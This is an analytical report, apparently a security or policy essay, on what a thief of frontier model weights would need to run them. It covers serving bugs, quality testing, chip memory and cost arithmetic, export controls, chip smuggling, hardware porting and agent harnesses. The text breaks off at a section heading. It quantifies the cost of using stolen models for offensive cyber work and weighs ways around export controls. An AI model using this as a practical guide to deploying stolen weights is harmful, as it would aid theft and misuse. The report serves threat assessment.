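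*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), the broadest recent check, asked hosts for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" and compared them with each model's usual answers. Of 96 hosted copies of 13 open-weight models, 92 were recognizably the model the host advertised. One copy sold as Llama 4 Maverick was Gemma 4. However, 22 copies gave answers that differed significantly from those of other hosts of the same model. Some of these differences had a simple cause. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering nearly every request at 11 hosts and did not reason on any request at three others.

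These results are an imperfect guide to how a thief would fare. Commercial hosts sometimes sacrifice quality to save money, while a thief may be willing to spend more per request. Hosts also have documentation, customers who complain and a developer who wants them to succeed. A competent thief could probably run a well-documented design about as well as a good host does. With an undocumented design, the thief would have to find errors that a host could look up.

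### What goes wrong

Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 had a serious problem on vLLM that engineers traced in detail. To check other companies' deployments, Moonshot had published a test that sends 4,000 requests and compares the tool calls with those from its own service. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while an engineer who ran the published weights on vLLM got 218, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

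Most of the loss occurred because vLLM discarded a setting that it did not recognize. As a result, the prompt lacked the markers that open the assistant's turn, and the model continued the user's text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the chat template then printed into the prompt as text. Finally, the code that reads tool calls rejected usable calls if their labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format.

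With Moonshot's help, the engineer raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Much of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens that the model can choose. The service also corrects the labels of old tool calls before the model reads them. Neither component was part of the published model, so even a complete copy of the model's files would have performed worse than the original service. A thief who took all of a model's files but not the surrounding service's code could lack similar components.

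Implementation errors can be small, as Google's Gemma shows. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (March 2024) listed eight problems in public versions of the model and its documentation. Unsloth, then a team of two brothers, makes software for retraining models. The table gives six of the problems, with the replies to a knock-knock joke. The correct reply was "Gemma who?"

| Problem | Effect |
|---|---|
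| Missing token at the start of the text | Gemma replied "Knock knock." |
| Extra word after the end-of-turn marker, from a typo in Google's report | Gemma replied "Gemma what?" |
| Missing line break after the opening of the model's turn | The reply began "Sure, here is the complete response:" |
| Positions stored in bfloat16 | Neighboring tokens late in a long text got the same position |
| A multiplier of 55.4256 where Google's code rounds to 55.5 | Inputs about 0.1% too small |
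| Exact instead of approximate activation function | Small numerical differences in each layer |

The rounding described earlier causes the position error. Unsloth showed that positions 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191 all became 8,192, so the position encoding could not tell what order those tokens were in. The problem did not appear with short texts. In the last two rows of the table, the less precise calculation is the correct one, because training adjusted the weights to it. Notes by AI Engineer on a talk by Daniel Han, one of the brothers, make this point about the activation function.

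Unsloth reported numerical errors and sample replies but no benchmark scores, so the overall loss of quality is unknown. Similar problems have affected other developers' models. For example, Unsloth found an incorrect token and an unwanted assistant prompt in the files Microsoft published for Phi-4, and reported that the bugs reduced accuracy.

The choice of chip can also cause a failure. Some older Nvidia processors support the 16-bit format float16 but not bfloat16. Float16 is more precise but cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Unsloth found that some values inside Gemma 3 exceeded this limit on such chips and became infinite. A thief running a stolen model on older or unusual hardware might need to change the calculation to avoid such errors.

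A thief short of memory may quantize the model further, but this can ruin it. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files of code-capable models from Ollama's official library. Seven each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although they produced text at normal speed. Patodiya rebuilt five of the failed files from the original weights and got exactly the same arrays, so the quantization method had ruined them, not file corruption.

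Calibration, which runs sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter most, repaired some of the damage. At three levels of quantization, it raised one model with 3 billion weights from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113. All seven failures involved heavily quantized models with at most 4 billion weights, so a frontier model would probably tolerate quantization better, though a thief would still have to test the result.

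### Errors by the developers themselves

Developers also make mistakes when running their own models. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how they arose.

One was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. On August 5 it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the problem was concentrated among certain users. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

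Another fault, a configuration error on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The most difficult fault involved the step that selects the next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be missing from the list. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August. Anthropic then switched to a slightly slower exact method.

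Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the decline users were reporting. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

OpenAI investigated complaints about its Codex coding agent the following month. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large fault, but tests showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose had also made answers switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

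These companies had the original code, the engineers who wrote it and millions of users, yet some faults lasted for weeks. A thief would have none of the original engineers and far fewer users to report problems. But a thief could run a much simpler system, with one type of chip and one group of servers, so no traffic could be misrouted between server types. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether using three hardware platforms was worth the difficulty. A thief could also use exact methods throughout and accept that they are slower.

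### Noticing a quiet loss of quality

Some faults are obvious as soon as someone uses the model. The software may crash, the output may be nonsense or mix languages, or most tool calls may fail. Patodiya's broken files ran at normal speed, but a test of 15 programming tasks exposed them after about 30 seconds of text generation.

Other faults make a model somewhat worse at hard or long tasks while its answers remain fluent. When the model gets a hard question wrong, you can't tell from the answer whether the model or the serving software was responsible. Moonshot AI explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it expanded its Kimi test for this reason, after users reported unexpectedly low benchmark scores. Many of these cases came from incorrect settings for choosing tokens.

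Moonshot's expanded test is an example of a good reference. It includes a mathematics test with long answers, which can reveal KV cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Another part checks whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format. Moonshot publishes the scores that a correct copy should reach, such as the 98.4% its own service scored on the 2025 AIME. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

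No company would provide such a test for a stolen closed model, but a thief could assemble a rough equivalent. The thief could compare the stolen copy's results with the benchmark scores developers publish at release or, if able to buy access to the original, send both the same prompts. Such comparisons can be cheap, as Parikh checked all 96 hosted copies for $7.20. Artificial Analysis now scores each host of gpt-oss-120b as a percentage of a reference service.

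Small differences are harder to measure. Suppose the original answers a fraction p₁ of questions correctly and the copy a fraction p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions for each model. A drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 questions, but a drop from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500. Putting the same questions to both models reduces these numbers somewhat. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and Epoch AI's results for gpt-oss varied between 74% and 80% as it changed prompts and settings, a range that it also saw with identical settings.

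For many purposes a thief could ignore a two-point loss. The loss matters more when a model works as an agent, because errors can accumulate. If a fault spoiled one step in a hundred, about 63% of 100-step tasks would contain at least one spoiled step. The model might recover from some of these, as Claude often did, but the thief would need long and expensive tests to find out how often.

Correct copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt, partly because rounding depends on which other requests are in the batch, so comparing exact wording is not a reliable way to find errors. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with random choice switched off. *DiFR* (2025) instead measures how far a host's output diverges from that of a trusted copy of the model. It tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000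 prompts and found large differences between them, but warned that some could come from harmless changes in format.

The public version of a closed model may also include text or components that the thief does not have. Parikh found that a one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, which suggests that a long hidden prompt preceded it. A thief could mistake the effect of such a prompt for a fault in the stolen copy. Sending thousands of test prompts would also leave a record with the developer, although the developer might find them hard to distinguish from ordinary benchmarking.

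Comparing a model's outputs with those from the developer's public interface is good enough to expose most serious faults. An unreleased model has no such interface and often no published scores. A thief could instead compare fast serving software with a slow, simple version that uses more precise arithmetic. This would catch errors in the faster code, but not a wrong chat template or a missing operation that both versions shared. Stolen internal test results would provide a better reference. Without them, the thief could compare the model with the developer's best public one and look for faults if it scored no higher. But if the stolen copy scored five points higher, the thief could not tell whether a correctly served copy would have scored ten points higher.

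## The chips needed to run a stolen model

A frontier model needs several chips just to hold its weights. An engineer can calculate the minimum number from the size of the weight file and a few details of the architecture. How many more chips a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do with the model.

### Memory for one copy

To run at a useful speed, a model has to keep its weights in the chips' fast memory, along with the KV cache of every open conversation and some working data:

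memory = P × b / 8 + KV cache + working data,

where P is the number of weights and b is the number of bits per weight. Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each therefore needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, hold 1,128 gigabytes, so the model just fits.

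Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is a real model of this size, with a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Local AI Master, a website for people who run models on their own hardware, lists its size as about 2 terabytes with 16-bit weights and 520 gigabytes with 4-bit weights. The site's minimum for serving the model is eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Together they hold only 640 gigabytes, so that minimum must be for the 4-bit version.

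In the 8-bit example, 128 gigabytes remain for the KV cache and working data. For ordinary attention, the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 8B has the general form

KV cache = 2 × L × n × d × s × w bytes,

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the size of a head, s the length of the conversation in tokens and w the number of bytes per stored number. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies this formula to Llama 3 70B and gets 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

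Some newer designs need much less memory per token. DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention stores 576 numbers (512 + 64) per token in each layer. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) calculates that these take 1,152 bytes, at two bytes each. Across the model's 61 layers, the total is 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports the same figure, rounded to 70 kilobytes, and compares it with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B.

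Suppose the trillion-weight model also has 61 layers, the number Lattice's *kimi-k25-specs* (2026) lists for Kimi K2.5, and compresses its cache in the same way. A 100,000-token conversation then takes 7 gigabytes, so up to 18 fit in the spare memory. With a cache like Llama 3.1 405B's, each would take 52 gigabytes and only two would fit. Either way, eight chips are enough for one user, but the cache limits how many agents can work at once.

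Commercial operators do not run models so close to the minimum. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI servers, notes that large systems such as SGLang reserve most of their chip memory for the cache. In the eight-chip example, the weights fill 89% of the memory, which leaves at most 11% for the cache.

### Speed

Because the chips have to read the active weights and the conversation's cache for every token, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

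tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, so eight of them can read 38.4. With 32 billion active weights at 8 bits, the model reads 32 gigabytes per token, which gives a limit of 1,200 tokens per second. A 100,000-token conversation adds 7 gigabytes of cache reads per token and lowers the limit to about 980. If the model used all trillion weights for every token, the limit would be 38. Mixture of experts therefore lets a thief run a very large model at a usable speed on a single server.

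Real systems are slower than this limit because the chips also spend time exchanging results and waiting for each other. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models these delays and the resulting trade-off between speed and cost per token. It gives the example of a hypothetical provider that serves Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights at 70 tokens per second on eight H100 chips. The bandwidth limit for that system would be about 190 tokens per second.

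By Singh's figures, an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but generating text for a single user with 16-bit weights requires only about one operation per byte. A chip with fast memory and modest computing speed can therefore run a stolen model quite well, even if it would be a poor choice for training one.

A mixture-of-experts model on one server gains less from batching than might be expected, because different conversations need different experts. Kimi K2.5 selects 8 of 384 experts for each token. If the choices were random, 50 conversations would together use

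1 − (1 − 8/384)⁵⁰ ≈ 65%

of the experts in each layer. The server would read roughly 650 gigabytes of weights at each step, plus 70 gigabytes of cache if every conversation held 20,000 tokens. It could take about 53 such steps per second and produce up to 2,700 tokens per second in total, a little over twice the limit for one conversation. Large operators get around this by distributing the experts over many servers and processing thousands of tokens together, so that each expert has plenty of work whenever a chip reads its weights.

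Chip rental prices vary with the provider and the market, but at an assumed $3 per H200 per hour, a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour. If the thief's software reaches half the bandwidth limit, the server produces about 4.8 million tokens an hour, at about $5 per million. Willison gives the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million output tokens. Even if a closed model needed ten times as much chip time per token as this example, a thief who kept the servers busy would pay no more than an ordinary customer.

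### Models of unknown size

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many weights their current frontier models have, so outsiders can only calculate a range. The memory requirement grows with the total number of weights, and the amount of reading per token grows with the number of active ones, so one can change without the other. A.X K2, a model built for a South Korean government program, has 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, but still has 33 billion active weights, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). It therefore needs more memory than its predecessor but reads about the same amount per token.

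The table shows how the minimum changes with model size. It assumes whole servers of eight H200 chips at the same $3 per chip-hour. The model with 10 trillion weights is hypothetical.

| Total weights | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | $576 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 16 | $1,152 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 4.25 | 1,488 GB | 16 | $1,152 |
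| 10 trillion | 4 | 5,000 GB | 40 | $2,880 |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10,000 GB | 72 | $5,184 |

Kimi K3 would also run more slowly per chip than the trillion-weight example. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active weights, so at 4.25 bits per weight the chips would have to read about 55 gigabytes for each token.

Renting the chips to run one copy costs from about $17,000 to $156,000 a month across the table. If a closed model turned out to be twice the size of the largest model in the table, it would need twice as many chips, but the rent would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

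### From one task to 10,000 agents

One copy of a model can do serious damage if a single task is dangerous enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

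Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The fastest run cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start. The test range also had no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-defended company could take longer and cost more.

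A thief with one task would pay more than the $168 estimated for model usage, because they would have to rent enough chips to run a whole copy of the model instead of sharing servers with thousands of others, as customers of a commercial service do. At the assumed rent, eight chips for 15.4 hours cost $370, and 72 chips cost about $3,300. Attacking several targets at once could lower the cost per target, and even $3,300 is small for an intrusion into a hardened network.

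Costs for similar work also differ widely between models. The Decoder reports that on AISI's earlier ranges, a test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Opus models are closed and their price includes whatever profit Anthropic makes, so the difference is a poor guide to how many chips each model needs.

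OpenAI ran a model at a much larger scale to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents, all running an unreleased model, worked on different versions of the problem. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. The agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first ones started, and by then the work on Navier–Stokes had used about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check.

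At GPT-6 Astra's public price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million, almost 39,000 times the cost of the median cyber-range run. This is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that OpenAI executives said the effort cost "millions of dollars". The unreleased model is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and may cost more or less to run.

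A thief with only a few servers would have to wait much longer for this work to finish. Producing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours requires an average of 410,000 per second. At half the bandwidth limit, the server in the earlier example produces about 1,350 per second, so the thief would need around 300 servers, or 2,400 chips. If the model required ten times as much chip time per token, the thief would need 24,000 chips. A single eight-chip server running the smaller model would take about three years to do the same work.

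Many uses fall between these two cases. Before the Navier–Stokes result, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. If they wrote at the same average rate as the larger group, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. In the trillion-weight example, three or four servers could have produced tokens at that rate.

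### Ord's argument about inference spending

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the growing use of computing power at inference could make stolen weights less valuable. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. With o1, OpenAI showed that a model could also do better by reasoning for longer before it answered, which costs more every time someone uses it.

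Ord considers a scenario in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers scale up inference 100-fold. A thief would save only the cost of training the model, and Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training to a given level falls about fourfold each year as methods and chips improve. At that rate, stealing weights that cost $200 million to train would save a thief $50 million after one year and $12.5 million after two. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which Ord argues would make up most of the total cost for anyone using the model as widely as customers use the leading ones.

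Ord's appendix gives a simple formula for the total computation a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of requests and I the number of tokens per answer. The weights save a thief the first two terms but not the third. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord suggests rough values of 10¹² weights, 10¹³ training tokens and 10³ tokens per answer. Inference then overtakes the main training run after 10¹⁰ requests, or 10 trillion tokens of output. The formula leaves out constant factors. In practice training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so the crossover would come later still.

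Very few thieves would generate that much text. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion output tokens, or 1.3% of the 10 trillion needed to reach the crossover in Ord's example. The agents also read a great deal of text, which the formula ignores, but the margin is large. Ord's argument is much stronger for a thief who wants to run a popular public service or supply a whole economy, since commercial developers usually use more computation for deployment than for training. A company worried about a single break-in of the kind AISI measured can take little reassurance from the argument.

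A thief with few chips might also get worse answers. Ord offers a rule of thumb that multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its training computation by five. By this rule, a thief who can run only a hundredth of the intended reasoning gets a model that performs as if its developer had trained it with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. Ord notes that extra inference helps much more with mathematics and programming than with tasks that don't benefit from long reasoning.

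### Training after 2024

Ord based the scenario on late-2024 reports that larger training runs were bringing disappointing gains, but allowed that training might continue at a slower pace. Open-weight models fitted this picture for a while. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, their sizes stayed near a trillion weights while developers worked on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

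By the summer of 2026, training runs were clearly growing again. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights. The model has 104 billion active weights, more than three times as many as Kimi K2.6, so training on each token takes about three times as much computation.

The evidence from closed models is less detailed but points to the same conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities partly to large investments in pretraining, the first long training run on text. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, describes the model's training run as OpenAI's largest so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was still training and improving at the time, and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version partway through the work.

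Inference also grew, so Ord was right about half of the scenario. But training has grown past the level of GPT-4, so a thief in 2026 avoids a much larger training bill than the scenario assumed.

Some of the gains from additional inference also end up in the weights. Developers can let a model reason at length, select the best results and train the next version to produce them directly. Ord illustrates this possibility with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. The program searched through possible moves, trained its network to predict the outcome of the search, and repeated the process. The finished program reached an Elo rating of about 5,185 with search, far above any human player, and 3,055 without it, roughly the level of a human professional. Someone who stole only the network and could not run the search would have had a strong player, although a far weaker one than DeepMind's.

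### Falling inference prices

Lower prices weaken Ord's argument further, but a thief does not benefit from every price cut. The median Zero Energy run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. On its general index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

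Both comparisons are between different models, so someone who stole GPT-6 Astra in September would not have had its successor's savings in November. Cheaper chips and faster serving software would make the old weights cheaper to run, but improvements in newer models would not. Those improvements would give everyone else a better or cheaper alternative, so the stolen copy would still lose value.

### Getting the chips

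The easiest way to get eight or sixteen suitable chips is to rent them. Renting a few servers to run a very large model is ordinary, since developers publish models of this size for anyone to use. *Kimi K3*, a guide on the website of the rental company Vast.ai, introduces customers to a model with 2.8 trillion weights. But the rental provider holds payment and network records that investigators could later obtain. Renting thousands of chips at short notice is much harder, since large customers often reserve them long in advance.

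Governments can restrict access more directly through export controls. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the early rules mainly limited arithmetic speed and the connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that does arithmetic much more slowly than the H200 but has 96 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Sixteen H20s could hold the trillion-weight model and read its weights faster than eight H200s. The US government required a license for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

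*DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from the US advocacy group ARI, predicts that future controls will center on chips designed for inference. For a stolen model, limits on memory and bandwidth would matter more than limits on arithmetic. Even with strict limits, it would be hard to prevent someone from running a single copy, because the few dozen chips needed are a very small share of what the industry sells.

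Smuggling is another problem for such controls. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network that they said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be about 4,000 chips. One such network could supply enough chips to run hundreds of copies of the trillion-weight model, or roughly enough to meet the smaller of the two Navier–Stokes estimates.

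A country's total computing power matters more for mass use. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and about 15% in China. The survey covered only part of the world's AI chips, and both countries have built a great deal since. China's share is still far more than anyone needs to run a few thousand agents, but it would become a constraint if China wanted to offer a stolen model to its whole population while its companies trained and served their own models on the same chips. Running a stolen model would draw on computing power that CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes as a limited resource for Chinese developers. CNAS argues that these developers save some of it by copying the behavior of US models.

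Ord adds that inference, unlike training, does not require one enormous data center. An operator can run copies in different places, as long as each site has enough chips for at least one copy. This makes it harder for governments to find a large deployment by looking for unusual power use or construction.

### Moving a model to different chips

The chips a thief can get may differ from those the developer used, such as the TPUs and Trainium chips that run some copies of Claude. A thief will more often have access to Nvidia chips or, in China, Huawei's Ascend chips. The weights are numbers that any of these chips can multiply, so most of the work of moving the model to different chips is in adapting the software that runs it.

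Large developers often store weights in pieces that match a particular arrangement of chips. Someone moving the model has to join the pieces and divide them again for the new arrangement. This is tedious but not difficult if the files record how the pieces fit together.

Adapting TPU code to Nvidia chips takes more effort. Developers usually write TPU programs in a system such as JAX, which also supports Nvidia hardware, so much of the code can run there with few changes. But they write the most heavily used steps by hand for one type of chip, and those steps need replacing. Free serving software already includes Nvidia versions of common operations, but an engineer has to write the Nvidia version of a new one. Coding agents can do much of this work because a program can check each new version against a slow, simple calculation of the same step.

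A thief may need more memory if the chips don't support the model's number format. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format for its weights and an 8-bit one for intermediate results, according to the Vast.ai guide. A chip without built-in support for the 4-bit format can still store the weights that way and convert them just before use, which slows the model somewhat. If the software can't do this conversion efficiently, the thief might have to store the weights at 8 bits, which would increase Kimi K3's size from about 1.5 to 2.8 terabytes.

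Even a correct program can be slow on unfamiliar hardware. Singh points out that Nvidia's B200 has two connected pieces of silicon and that AMD's MI300X divides its computing units among eight, so some parts of the memory are easier to reach from one piece than from another. The same software can run at very different speeds depending on where it places the cache. A thief running a single task could accept the slower speed, but an operator whose 2,400 chips ran at half speed would need another 2,400 to do the same work.

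Huawei has shown that a published model can be adapted to run on its chips. In 2025 its engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, on Ascend 910C chips. The chips did not support the original 8-bit floating-point format, so the engineers converted the weights to 8-bit integers and reported similar accuracy. A thief could not count on having the engineers' thorough knowledge of the hardware or the model's full documentation. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight would hold the trillion-weight model with only 24 gigabytes to spare, and a thief would probably use sixteen.

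## System prompts, tools and agent harnesses

A stolen model needs a harness, as well as chips and serving software, to edit a program or break into a network. Developers put a lot of engineering work into their harnesses. A thief who copied the weights from an inference server might not find the harness there, because products such as Codex run it on the customer's computer.

### How a harness works

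Most harnesses repeat the same cycle as Codex. They run each tool call and return the result to the model until it requests no more or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. mini-SWE-agent, a free harness for programming tasks, does little more than this. Its only tool is a command line, and its developers advertise it as 100 lines of code.

Other harnesses offer the model several separate tools. Each tool has a text definition that gives its name and arguments and describes what it does. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues built a harness with eight general tools, for reading, writing, editing, listing, finding and searching files, fetching web pages and running commands. The harness blocks edits to a file that the model has not read or that has changed since the model read it. If a tool fails, the harness returns the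 error message as an ordinary result so that the model can try something else. If the model keeps repeating the same call, the harness adds a reminder to try a different approach.

To stay within the context window, this harness saves long, old tool results to disk and replaces them with short stubs once the conversation passes a first threshold. Past a second threshold, it has the model summarize the oldest part of the conversation. The model can retrieve a saved result with another tool, a simple form of memory, but models rarely did so in the tests, and the option did not improve accuracy. The harness also keeps the model's plan outside the conversation and adds the current version to every request, so trimming can't remove it.

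A harness can run agents in parallel by opening more conversations with the same model, each with its own task and context window. The first agent receives only the others' conclusions, which saves space in its own window. In Triframe, one of the harnesses in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a second agent advises the first before every action.

Because each step sends the whole input again, long runs use a lot of tokens. If the system prompt and tool definitions take up P tokens and each step adds h tokens to the conversation, a run of n steps without trimming needs

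total input = n × P + h × n(n − 1) / 2.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the fixed prompt sent at every step at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the free harness OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. On a set of hard programming tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 500 tokens, the run would need 4.4 million input tokens in Claude Code and 5.0 million in mini-SWE-agent. In the paper's tests, mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness, also used the most tokens with this model. With a KV cache, nearly all of the repeated text takes much less compute to process than new text.

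### System prompts

The weight file does not contain the system prompt, which is the text that a harness or chat product puts at the start of every conversation. The system prompt may describe the model's role, give the date, explain when to use each tool, and set rules for formatting answers or refusing requests.

Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic began publishing those for its Claude apps in August 2024, although it left out some of the tool instructions. xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. OpenAI did not publish an equivalent for ChatGPT at the time, but the public code for Codex includes its instructions. Users have also extracted hidden prompts from many chatbots, though outsiders cannot be sure that these copies are complete.

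For programming, a long prompt seems to add little. Claude Code's prompt and tool definitions are about 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's. Yet Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, and 37 in one run with mini-SWE-agent. A thief without the original prompt would probably lose more of the product's tone and rules than of the model's ability.

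A badly written prompt can do more harm than a short one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find it, while the harness's instructions were to answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

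### Experiments that found large effects

Several research groups have kept a model fixed and changed only the harness. Many of them use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The agent receives a problem report and a copy of the code, and must change the code to pass a set of tests.

Some of the largest gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses 50 of these problems. According to its results page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a harness for this kind of task, and 34% with a general-purpose harness that has the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. With the same two harnesses, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini 50% and 2%, respectively. Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialized harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on these tasks.

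The same leaderboard includes CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of 45 published papers from their code. The page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 42% with CORE-Agent, the harness written for this benchmark, and 33% with the general-purpose harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a run of the model in Claude Code, and the page for *Claude Code* lists a score of 78%. After correcting a few grading errors by hand, the organizers announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

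Epoch AI reported differences between harnesses of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench tasks in three harnesses of their own. The simplest had no context trimming, retries or checks. The fullest trimmed the context, checked each step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. It raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points over the simplest, while changing the model within one harness moved them by only 2.5 to 5 points.

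*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared a basic and an improved version of a harness in small and large context windows. The basic version kept the whole conversation and ended the run when the window was full. The improved version began shortening old tool results when the window was half full. It kept the newest four in full and halved the length allowed for the others each time their age doubled. It also warned the model about repeating itself. In a window of 20,480 tokens, the improved version raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Three other open-weight models also improved, one from 22 to 53. In a window of 262,144 tokens the gain disappeared, with 102 tasks solved in the basic version and 101 in the improved one.

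### Experiments that found small effects

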